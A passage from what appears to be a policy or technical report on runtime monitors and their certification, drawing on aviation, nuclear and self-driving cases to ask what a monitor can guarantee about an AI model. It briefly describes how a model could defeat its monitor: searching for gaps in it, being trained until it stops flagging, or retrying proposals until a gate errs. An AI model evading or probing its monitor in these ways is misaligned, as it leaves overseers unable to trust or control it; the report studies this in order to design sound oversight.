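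Someone still has to show that the constraints, the vehicle model and the assumed limits on wind and other disturbances are correct. The argument also requires every command from the network to go through the filter.

### Controllers that supply evidence

A switch or a filter needs reliable information about where the dangers are. This is easy for a drone near a mapped fence but much harder for a self-driving car, which has to recognise unexpected obstacles and usually relies on large neural networks to do so. *Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues) argues that a conventional monitor for such a car can't meet three requirements at once: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when necessary, and preventing harm across a wide range of normal conditions. Meeting the last two requirements takes sophisticated perception, which makes the monitor too complex to verify. Automatic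 emergency braking gives up some protection instead, since it may brake too late to prevent a collision.

Their design, developed largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives the difficult work to the main controller. The controller must send the monitor a certificate containing its proposed action and sensor readings that show the action is safe. The certificate can also include an interpretation of the readings, such as where the lane lines are. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to submit but can't fake them. The monitor only checks the certificate, which is easier than producing it, just as checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it.

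Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale car with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light and records each reflection as a point. Snowflakes also reflect the light, so the controller had to remove their points and submit enough of the rest, as a certificate, to show that the lane ahead was clear. The monitor checked that the submitted points spanned the lane without a wide gap. In tests that used confetti as snow, the monitor accepted certificates when the lane was clear. The researchers then made the controller mistake thin plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, for snow. The controller removed the cables' points, which left a gap, so the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller.

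The monitor could be so small because its designers had decided in advance what would count as enough evidence. At one setting, it could rule out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at a distance of 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles an hour. That was enough to rule out a car but not a motorcycle. The monitor also couldn't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size. A second version, which checked lane markings in camera images, failed when the paint had faded or other cars hid the lines. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, too slow for a production car.

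An AI agent could face a similar requirement. For each payment, for example, it might have to attach a bank's signed record of the customer's consent. A monitor could easily check the signature. For less routine actions, it is harder to say beforehand what evidence would be enough.

### Automatic recovery on fighter jets

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. It prevents pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, a type of crash that accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The monitored component is the pilot, who may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious.

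The system uses terrain data and a model of the aircraft to predict the path a recovery would take. Air Force Reserve Command says it takes over the instant that path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the ground, then returns control to the pilot. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and that pilots found this one familiar from their training.

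The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. It does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Each exclusion leaves a gap in protection, but the designers judged that an unwanted manoeuvre could be worse.

Pilots can also switch the system off, so they had to find it tolerable. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground. They set the limit at 1.5 seconds, because an alert pilot would normally have pulled up before then. The monitor can therefore act in those last 1.5 seconds without annoying the pilot or hitting the ground.

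Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015) and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who expected pilots to turn the system off after a single false activation.

Air Combat Command reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.18% per recovery, which may be acceptable for a protection system that acts only in emergencies. Lyons and colleagues mention a broader design target of preventing up to 98% of the kinds of accident seen in the past.

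In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. An expert at the laboratory considers ground collisions "essentially solved" on the F-16 versions that first received the system.

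Neither organisation says how often the system has activated unnecessarily in service. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, engineers made small changes after 2010 to widen the protection and reduce nuisance activations. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that operational pilots generally accepted the system and trusted it appropriately, but also that a cockpit cue showing when a recovery was near might change how they flew. Lyons and colleagues had raised a similar concern that pilots who trusted the system too much might fly more aggressively. So evidence about how a component behaved before it had a monitor may not describe how it behaves afterwards.

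Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a monitor can prevent accidents without anyone verifying every decision of the component it guards. But it has advantages that a monitor for a general-purpose AI model might lack. The ground doesn't move, engineers have mapped it, and the same manoeuvre avoids it in most situations. Pilots also don't try to defeat the system. The Air Force trains and tests its pilots as well, so Auto GCAS isn't an example of the strong form of monitor certification.

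### A neural network on the runway

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, applied the method to a learned component in a project for DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a neural network that estimates the position of a runway or taxiway centreline from camera images. The aircraft steers by this estimate on the ground, so an error could take it off the pavement.

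Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline by conventional means. One uses satellite positioning, another finds the line in camera images with ordinary edge and pattern detection, and the third uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration. A selector continually picks the monitor whose estimate has the highest confidence. The selector uses the inertial monitor only when both of the others are unavailable, and that monitor starts from the best estimate either of them supplied.

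A component called the contingency manager then orders the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when the aircraft can return to normal speed. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that both components were correct.

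To test the design, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases to keep the aircraft safe. These tests show that the design can catch a network with an obvious weakness, but Cofer gives no miss rate or false alarm rate. The proofs cover only the selector and the contingency manager, not the accuracy of the three monitors' estimates.

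Cofer left open whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the learned component. The Collins system shows why this is difficult. A network is most useful where conventional methods can't find the centreline, but conventional monitors can't check the network there. In those places the system slows or stops the aircraft, so the network's extra ability helps only where a simpler method can confirm that it is safe to continue.

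## How much confidence a monitor can add

Suppose a complex component does something unsafe in one case in 1,000, and tests show that its monitor misses one unsafe case in 100. If the system fails only when both go wrong, it will fail in one case in 100,000, provided the monitor catches this component's errors as often as it caught the errors in the tests. But it may catch them less often. If the component goes wrong mainly in cases that the monitor tends to miss, the failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000, the same as with no monitor.

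A regulator therefore needs to know when it is valid to multiply two such figures. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that a similar multiplication is valid if the monitor is so simple that it may have no dangerous faults.

### One complex channel and one that may be perfect

The idea grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems, called channels, that can each shut down the reactor on their own. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so its target was to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary channel is hard-wired and does much less. The reactor fails to shut down only if both channels fail on the same demand.

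Littlewood and Rushby use a different kind of probability for each channel. The complex channel has a probability p of failing on a randomly chosen demand. The simple channel has a probability q of being imperfect, meaning it would fail on at least one demand. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains q by considering all the programs that equally competent teams might write for the same task with the same methods. The probability of drawing an imperfect program from this collection is q.

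The proof has three steps:

1. A perfect simple channel would shut down the reactor on every demand. The system can therefore fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect.
2. An imperfect simple channel might still catch some failures, but the proof assumes the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex channel does.
3. Whether the simple channel has a fault is a fixed fact about its design. If assessors already know p and q, learning that the simple channel is imperfect doesn't change the chance that the complex channel will fail on the next demand. They can therefore multiply the two probabilities.

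P(both channels fail on a demand) ≤ p × q

If p is one in 1,000 and q is one in 100, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 300,000 failure-free demands to show this by testing the whole system, but only about 3,000 to show that the complex channel meets its own target. Instead of running the remaining tests, they supply evidence that the simple channel is perfect, such as a formal specification and a proof that the software satisfies it. Littlewood and Rushby mention aircraft guidelines that allow a level C component with a level A monitor to count as a level A system, and they see their results as a possible formal foundation for such rules. They suggest that values of q from 10^-2 to 10^-4 are credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such a probability.

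The term q is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, which is different from its miss rate. A monitor that misses one unsafe case in 100 is certainly imperfect, so its q is 1 and the bound is no better than p. AI models used as monitors have measurable miss rates, so adding one does not improve the bound.

The strong form of monitor certification allows no evidence about the model, so a regulator would have to set p to 1, which makes the bound equal to q. To reach a bound of one in 100,000, assessors would need to be 99.999% sure that the monitor was perfect. That is ten times stricter than the most optimistic value in Littlewood and Rushby's range.

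The independence in the proof might also not hold for an AI model. If a model searches for gaps in its monitor, or its developers train it until the monitor stops flagging it, the model may behave unsafely more often when the monitor has a gap. Multiplying by p would then understate the risk, and only the weaker bound of q would hold.

### Why two reliable channels are not enough

When both channels are too complex to be perfect, the calculation needs to include how often they fail together. Suppose that 99% of demands are easy and neither channel fails on them, while each channel fails on 10% of the hard ones. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. If their failures are unrelated within the hard group, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate of one in a million that would result if they failed independently across all demands. In general,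 the probability of a joint failure is the product of the two channels' failure probabilities plus the covariance of their difficulty, a measure of how far the same demands are hard for both. Assessors rarely know this covariance and can't easily estimate it.

The classic test of independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million more. They were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They failed together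 on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the mathematics of the problem. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers handled only one of these cases. Supporters of the multi-version method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered only one problem, and it concluded that multiple versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless.

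Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests came from several developers' models and used three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty programs drew the wrong circle around three points. Even so, taking the majority answer from three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

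*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which twelve models were given 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when the same model had written all three. Both studies tested programs written by models, not models monitoring each other, but they give a regulator reason to expect that a second AI model would be a useful check that adds much less confidence than multiplying failure rates suggests.

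Changing the component that a monitor watches can also change how well the monitor works. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a self-driving car controlled by a neural network, with a conventional monitor that used lidar to decide when to brake. They tested the same monitor with five successive versions of the network. With extra vehicles on the road and no monitor, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second. When both had the monitor, the fifth crashed 18% more often than the second. The monitor prevented 75% of the crashes the second version would have caused but only 60% of the fifth version's, because the crashes that the fifth version still caused were harder to prevent.

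An engineer who measured the monitor on the second version and applied the result to the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate, averaged over all traffic conditions, by 39%. The simulated car was far more dangerous than a real one, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that such an error is possible, not as evidence that it is common. They conclude that engineers must reassess the whole system after every change to the learned component. A regulator using the strong form could not require this. Only a monitor that prevented every crash, whichever controller was driving, would avoid the problem entirely.

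### Doubts about both channels at once

Even for a possibly perfect monitor, assessors have to estimate p and q, and the same evidence can affect both estimates. If the complex channel fails a test, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements. The developers of the simple channel may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that such a fault would make the system fail on every demand. The bound becomes:

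C + (1 − C) × p × q

With C at 10^-5, p at 10^-3 and q at 10^-2, this is about 2 × 10^-5. If engineers improved both p and q to 10^-4, the product would fall to 10^-8, but the total would still be about 10^-5. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a probability below 10^-5 for common-cause faults. Beyond a certain point, then, assessors can give a better monitor almost no further credit unless they also become more confident about what the two channels share.

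Littlewood and Rushby are more optimistic about monitors whose limits come directly from the safety case for the whole system. Developers build the complex component from different, more detailed requirements, so it and the monitor are less likely to contain the same mistake. The calculation still needs a separate term for equipment they share, such as sensors.

In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The crew landed at Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel, and the aircraft used whichever one tested as healthier. Both had faults, and the one in use couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed that device's alarm unless both control computers had failed. The flawed health test therefore blocked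 the monitor's alarm as well as the fuel transfer.

Perfection is hard to establish by testing, because a monitor that fails extremely rarely can produce the same long clean run as one that never fails. Zhao and colleagues found that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite number of clean tests might not increase an assessor's confidence in perfection. They therefore allow the simple channel to be "quasi-perfect", with a failure probability below some tiny limit r. If q is now the probability that the channel misses this standard, the bound is r × (1 − q) + p × q. With the earlier values of p and q, setting r at one in a million gives about 1.1 × 10^-5, slightly worse than the bound for a possibly perfect channel. At one in 10,000, the bound is ten times higher, and the monitor's rare failures account for most of it.

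### The cost of false activations

Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the A340's designers made the warning computer ignore the fuel alarm in order to prevent false alarms. A monitor checks all the time, so it can intervene by mistake even if the component never misbehaves. Leaving out the terms for shared equipment, Littlewood and Rushby's limit on the total risk per hour is:

risk ≤ c₁ × f × q₁ + c₂ × g × q₂

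In the first half, which covers missed failures, c₁ is the cost of one, f is how often the component behaves unsafely, and q₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting unsafe behavior. In the second half, which covers false activations, c₂ is the cost of one, q₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause them, and g is how often they would happen if it has such a fault.

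Suppose a component causes a $1 million accident once every 1,000 hours. Without a monitor, the expected cost is $1,000 an hour. If q₁ is one in 1,000, the monitor reduces this to at most $1 an hour. Suppose also that q₂ is one in 100, and that a monitor with a fault that causes false activations would activate falsely once every 100 hours. If each false activation costs $10,000, this adds at most $1 an hour. If a false activation could cause a $1 million accident, it adds as much as $100 an hour, and most of the remaining risk comes from the monitor.

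This is why Littlewood and Rushby consider a q₁ of one in 1,000 useful but say that q₂ might have to be as low as one in a million where false activations are serious. q₂ can be higher if testing shows that g is small.

A monitor can also do harm while working exactly as specified. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. One of its monitors treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as implausible, and so as a sign of a failed data connection. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the main instrument displays went blank for a while as the pilots tried to recover.

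More confidence that the monitor met its specification wouldn't have helped, because a high roll rate was a poor indicator of a failed connection. Littlewood and Rushby point out that such an indicator may work better in some situations than others, so engineers must assess its reliability separately from the monitor's perfection. Similarly, a program that blocks every message containing certain words could find those words perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether a message is dangerous.

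### A guarantee for any component

Littlewood and Rushby's bound includes the component's failure rate, p, so a new AI model would need a new estimate of p. The strong form of monitor certification requires a guarantee that holds for any component. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) examine when such a guarantee would hold. In their design, the component proposes actions and a monitor, which they call a gate, decides which ones the system may carry out.

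They start with a common design that gives no such guarantee. The gate tests each proposal separately and has a 5% chance of admitting an unacceptable one. After a rejection, the component tries again. If every proposal is unacceptable and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k proposals gets through is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

This comes to 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. Even a component that isn't hostile may get many tries, because developers routinely let planners and language models make several attempts. The risk is higher if the gate's errors never coincide than if they are independent, because their probabilities then add up, reaching 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. Retries add no risk only if the errors coincide completely, so that the gate wrongly admits either all of the proposals or none.

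To prevent this inflation, the gate has to control its chance of error for all permitted actions together. Call an action acceptable if it keeps the system within its safety rules and leaves the fallback able to take over. At step t, let Vₜ be the set of acceptable actions and Sₜ the set that the gate permits. Wan and colleagues' guarantee rests on three conditions:

1. The permitted set is jointly sound. With high probability, it contains no unacceptable action at all, or in symbols, Sₜ ⊆ Vₜ. The component can make as many proposals as it likes without increasing the chance of error, because the gate has already fixed the set.
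2. Nothing bypasses the gate. The system carries out the component's proposal gₜ only if gₜ ∈ Sₜ, and otherwise engages the fallback. The component has no other way to act.
3. The fallback has a design-time certificate. Before deployment, engineers show that the system stays safe if every permitted set is sound and the system only ever carries out permitted actions or engages the fallback. This argument has at most a probability η of being wrong, whichever component is connected.

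A gate usually can't observe the state of the world exactly. It works with a set of states that its observations leave open, and should permit only actions that are acceptable in all of them. Over T steps, the guarantee is then:

P(safety violation) ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Γ | Limit on the probability that the true state is ever outside the gate's set of possible states during the T steps |
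| εₜ | Limit on the probability that, at step t, the gate permits an action that is unacceptable in one of those possible states |
| Σεₜ | The sum of these limits over all T steps |
| η | Limit on the probability that the design-time certificate is wrong |

If the state estimate always includes the true state and the gate applies its rule correctly, the gate permits only acceptable actions, and a valid certificate then ensures safety. A violation therefore requires an error in the state estimate, the gate's calculation or the certificate, so its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of those three errors.

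For example, if Γ and η are each 0.1% and the gate's rule is a fixed calculation that is always correct, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 0.2%. If the gate instead tests random samples and has a one in 100,000 chance of error at each step, Σεₜ adds 1 percentage point to that limit. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend fixed calculations for the gate, which leave the state estimate as its only statistical part.

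The bound does not depend on the component's quality or objectives. It holds even for an adversarial component that has access to the true state and the set of actions the gate permits. Developers could replace the model mid-task without weakening the guarantee, although a poor model would trigger the fallback more often.

Wan and colleagues also prove that no condition weaker than joint soundness can give this kind of guarantee about actions. If the permitted set contains an unacceptable action, some possible component will choose it. The worst-case probability of carrying out an unacceptable action therefore equals the probability that the set contains one. However, joint soundness isn't necessary for safety, because an action that doesn't qualify as acceptable may still be harmless.

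Engineers have to establish the conditions themselves. Wan and colleagues assume that someone can specify which actions are acceptable in each state, and they do not say how to obtain the fallback's certificate. Γ must also hold for every component, so calibrating the state estimate while one particular model is running isn't enough. The estimate must also be right about every quantity simultaneously. If a gate tracks 13 quantities with a 95% interval for each, and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are correct only 51% of the time.

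The no-bypass rule also forbids a gate from skipping its checks when the component reports high confidence, since a hostile component can always do so. A gate may safely use the component's suggestions to narrow the set of permitted actions, because this can't add an unacceptable one. The MIT design in which a controller chooses the sensor readings for its monitor would need a check that stays sound whatever readings the controller chooses.

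The theorem covers a single gate. An AI agent that can send email, spend money and run code might have a separate gate for each, and Wan and colleagues note that the calculation would have to be redone for such a system.

### When the gate cannot tell safe from unsafe

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every gate with incomplete information. Suppose an AI model may give a piece of attack code to an engineer who is testing their own company's security, but not to a criminal. Three quantities describe the gate's problem:

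- α is the gate's maximum probability of permitting an unacceptable action when the user is the criminal.
- β is its maximum probability of refusing the code when the user is the engineer.
- δ measures how well the gate can tell the two situations apart. It is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event that the gate can observe, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the gate can always distinguish them.

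Wan and colleagues prove that:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

The gate permits the code with probability at least 1 − β for the engineer and at most α for the criminal. Because its decision depends only on what it observes, these two probabilities differ by at most δ, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which rearranges to the result above.

If the engineer and the criminal type identical requests and the gate has no other information, δ is 0. A gate that serves the criminal at most 1% of the time must then refuse the engineer at least 99% of the time. If an identity check raises δ to 0.9, the minimum refusal rate for the engineer falls to 9%. Using a more capable AI model as the gate would not change this limit unless the model had more information.

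A system can be safe without resolving the ambiguity. Its designers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by giving access only to engineers whose identity they have verified. Or the gate can permit only actions that are acceptable in both situations, such as explaining how to repair the security flaw. If no action is acceptable in both, the gate has to use the fallback, which for a chatbot might be a refusal.

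## How aviation regulators have treated run-time assurance

Aviation authorities accepted monitors long before anyone wanted to use one on a neural network. Brat and Pai give satellite navigation as an example. An aircraft's receiver can compare its measured distances to several satellites and warn the crew if one measurement is inconsistent with the others. This allows the aircraft to detect a bad signal even though its manufacturer can't control the satellites.

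Manufacturers control their own software, so an authority can reasonably expect them to make it work correctly. The conventional rules give some credit for monitoring software, up to a limit.

### Monitors in conventional certification

ARP4754 is the industry guideline that engineers use to assign design assurance levels to aircraft functions. Under its 2010 edition, ARP4754A, a function that could cause a catastrophe by itself gets level A. If a catastrophe would take errors in two independent functions, engineers can develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to a lower level. That lower level depends on what the function's errors could do alone, but it can't be below C.

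To be independent, the two functions need different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement can't make both of them wrong. Their hardware and software must be not just separate but different enough that a single design error is unlikely to affect both.

The software standard DO-178C applies this reasoning to monitors. Engineers may lower the level of monitored software to the one that fits the loss of its function. In return, they must show three things:

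1. The monitor meets the level that fits the worst failure it guards against.
2. It detects the faults its designers built it to detect, under all the necessary conditions.
3. The failure that causes the hazard can't also disable the monitor.

In the earlier example of a learned navigation function, the worst remaining effect after adding a monitor and fallback was an unplanned climb. The severity of that effect alone might allow level D, but the floor in ARP4754A keeps the function at level C.

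By Rushby's count, level C drops only nine of level A's 66 objectives. Those nine include some of the most expensive testing, but level C still requires developers to trace code to detailed requirements, which they can't do for neural networks. Level D is less demanding, because developers mainly have to show that the finished software meets its high-level requirements. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a low-criticality learned system can meet every objective in the current standards, given certain assumptions about how its developers work.

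Conventional certification therefore already includes something like the weak form of monitor certification. However, its minimum assurance level for a learned component in a function whose failure could be catastrophic would still carry objectives that the component can't easily meet.

### ASTM's standard for complex functions

Drone makers who wanted to use learned or adaptive software needed an alternative to conventional certification. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), known as F3269-17, offered run-time assurance as a way to give an aviation authority evidence of safety. It was meant for functions that would take more than a reasonably practicable effort to certify conventionally. ASTM listed difficulties such as writing the requirements, eliminating unintended behaviour and producing the necessary test cases.

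Even so, the 2017 edition required manufacturers to design, test and validate the complex function so that it would perform as intended. If the fallback took over repeatedly during one flight, the complex function might be performing badly. Manufacturers also had to minimize false alarms, because they undermine users' confidence.

Nagarajan and colleagues trace a related idea to a 2016 study by Hook and colleagues of cheap autopilots for small crewed aeroplanes. The idea is that an applicant need not treat the complex function as a complete black box, and could claim partial credit for any assurance work its developers had already done. This is close to the weak form, in which evidence about the component still counts but can be incomplete.

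ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the second edition, dropped "unmanned" from the title. It was still intended for drones, but it was thought that it might also apply to some aspects of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. It describes run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual practice of showing before flight that engineers developed each component properly.

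The alternative is commercially attractive because a manufacturer could use a component whose source code it can't obtain, or a car part that has a long service history but lacks the records aviation requires. It could also upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, much as the strong form of monitor certification would let AI developers replace their models. In exchange, ASTM requires the monitor, switch and fallback to meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment.

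Nagarajan and colleagues, who include specialists from the FAA and Boeing, also describe examples written for the new edition. The FAA's Mike Vukas contributed the example of an autopilot that uses machine learning and keeps learning in flight. A monitor and fallback limit what the autopilot can do, and if they fail, the pilot can disengage it or take the controls. The German Aerospace Center contributed the example of a cargo drone that flies low over unpopulated areas. If the drone crosses a virtual fence, the system ends the flight to keep it from flying over people.

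The autopilot's monitor has to keep an aircraft flying safely with someone on board, whereas the cargo drone's only has to ensure that the drone comes down in the right place, which is much easier to show. European rules for some drone operations already scale the requirements to the risk of each mission, so a monitor that confines a drone to empty land can reduce the evidence an operator needs about the rest of the aircraft.

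ASTM expected applicants to use F3269 as a means of compliance. The relevant authority decides whether they can, and the FAA isn't committed to accepting a standard even if its staff helped write it.

### Does a monitor replace assurance or add to it?

Brat and Pai wrote their 2023 report partly to inform the FAA, and their recommendations match F3269-21 on most points. The main exception is that Brat and Pai would keep the full requirement to assure the complex function.

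They argue that ASTM's warning against using a monitor to make up for poor design supports their position, because the conventional assurance objectives are the basis for judging whether a design is poor. A defender of ASTM's approach could answer that tests of the finished function can also expose a poor design, but such tests would run into the same statistical limits that make run-time assurance attractive.

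The disagreement matters most when a manufacturer uses a component that someone else built. ASTM's approach would let the manufacturer use it without inspecting its internals, while Brat and Pai's would require evidence that the manufacturer could produce only with the supplier's help. Many companies that build on frontier AI are in this position, because they pay for access to a model whose weights and training data they can't inspect. A regulator could approve their products without involving the model's developer if it followed ASTM, but not if it followed Brat and Pai.

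Brat and Pai argue that the component needs assurance even if the monitor and fallback are perfect, because hazards can emerge from interactions between the parts. Suppose that a delivery drone's network keeps steering towards the fence around an airport. Each time, the monitor correctly makes the drone brake to a hover, until the battery runs out above a busy road and the drone crashes.

Engineers could prevent this accident by adding a battery limit to the monitor, and they could add similar limits for any other interactions they think of. Assuring the component gives some protection against the interactions they overlook. Brat and Pai don't estimate how often those would cause accidents, so it is hard to say how much safety their stricter rule would add for its cost.

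These recommendations are preliminary and not binding, but NASA has continued in the same direction. A later NASA report identifies the evidence applicants need about a learned component itself, mainly for neural networks that developers train before deployment and then leave unchanged.

### How MCAS created a hazard

Brat and Pai also recommend that engineers identify and mitigate any hazards that the monitor adds to the system. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX shows how serious such hazards can be.

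The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made its nose tend to rise when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. If a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

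Boeing's MCAS worked similarly to run-time assurance, comparing a sensor reading with a threshold and intervening automatically. It was not run-time assurance in the strict sense, because Boeing did not add it to guard an unverified component. The original version relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

In October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave readings that were far too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

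Boeing's safety assessment had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a major failure, two classes below catastrophic, because Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the problem. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula for the risk of a monitor, this means Boeing had badly underestimated the harm from a false activation.

The redesigned system compares both sensors, which makes a false activation less likely. It also acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Those two changes limit the harm if a false activation happens anyway.

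Brat and Pai's recommendations would have addressed the sensor problem, since they require a monitor to confirm that its inputs are valid. MCAS also shows that engineers setting a monitor's level must consider the worst accident it could cause as well as the worst one it should prevent. An AI monitor that can only withhold a message can do limited damage, but one that can cancel payments or shut down servers needs its own hazard analysis.

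### The FAA's three questions

By 2024, the FAA faced a growing number of proposals to put AI in aircraft. In its roadmap that year, it expected its existing regulations to be adequate for "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, but acknowledged that its software guidance was inadequate.

The FAA treated run-time assurance as a topic for research. It described the technique as a common way to keep a system's output below a preset threshold, and thought that engineers might be able to extend it to learned systems. An investigation would have to answer three questions:

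1. Was the evaluation model designed correctly?
2. Why is the secondary system only a backup, if it can guarantee safe performance?
3. How confident can anyone be that the secondary system really can guarantee this?

The first question applies to the monitor's model of safe behaviour, which can be wrong even if the monitor follows it perfectly.

In many cases, a good answer to the second question is that the backup is safe but not very useful. A drone that only hovers can't deliver a parcel, and an F-16 that only rolls upright and pulls up can't complete a mission. The question is harder to answer when the backup does the job almost as well as the complex function. The applicant would then be adding a poorly understood component, and the risk that the monitor misses one of the component's errors, for a small gain in performance.

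A guarantee for the backup may also be insufficient because a backup that would be safe flying the whole journey might be unable to recover from a situation that the complex function had created. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that engineers verify the backup from every viable state in which the monitor could switch to it. This is harder than verifying it as a primary system, because the complex function can put the aircraft in situations that the backup would never have entered by itself.

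The third question is how strong the evidence must be. The FAA did not say what level of confidence it would accept. It planned to finish a study by the end of 2025 on whether a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real system, could monitor AI during operation.

The roadmap also differs from ASTM on updates. One of ASTM's aims was to let manufacturers improve a complex function after certification without changing much of the approval. The FAA would require safety assurance for each new version of a learned system, and it noted that this limits how often developers can update one. It thought systems that continue to learn in service, like the autopilot in Vukas's example, might need new regulations, and it gave research on them a lower priority.

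The FAA encouraged companies to begin with functions whose failure would have minor effects. It thought the authorities might agree within three to five years on methods for learned systems in highly critical functions, if research and collaboration went well.

### A neural network at level D

Collins Aerospace took up the invitation with a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. The function is level D and uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (who works at Collins), describes how the company obtained the FAA's agreement.

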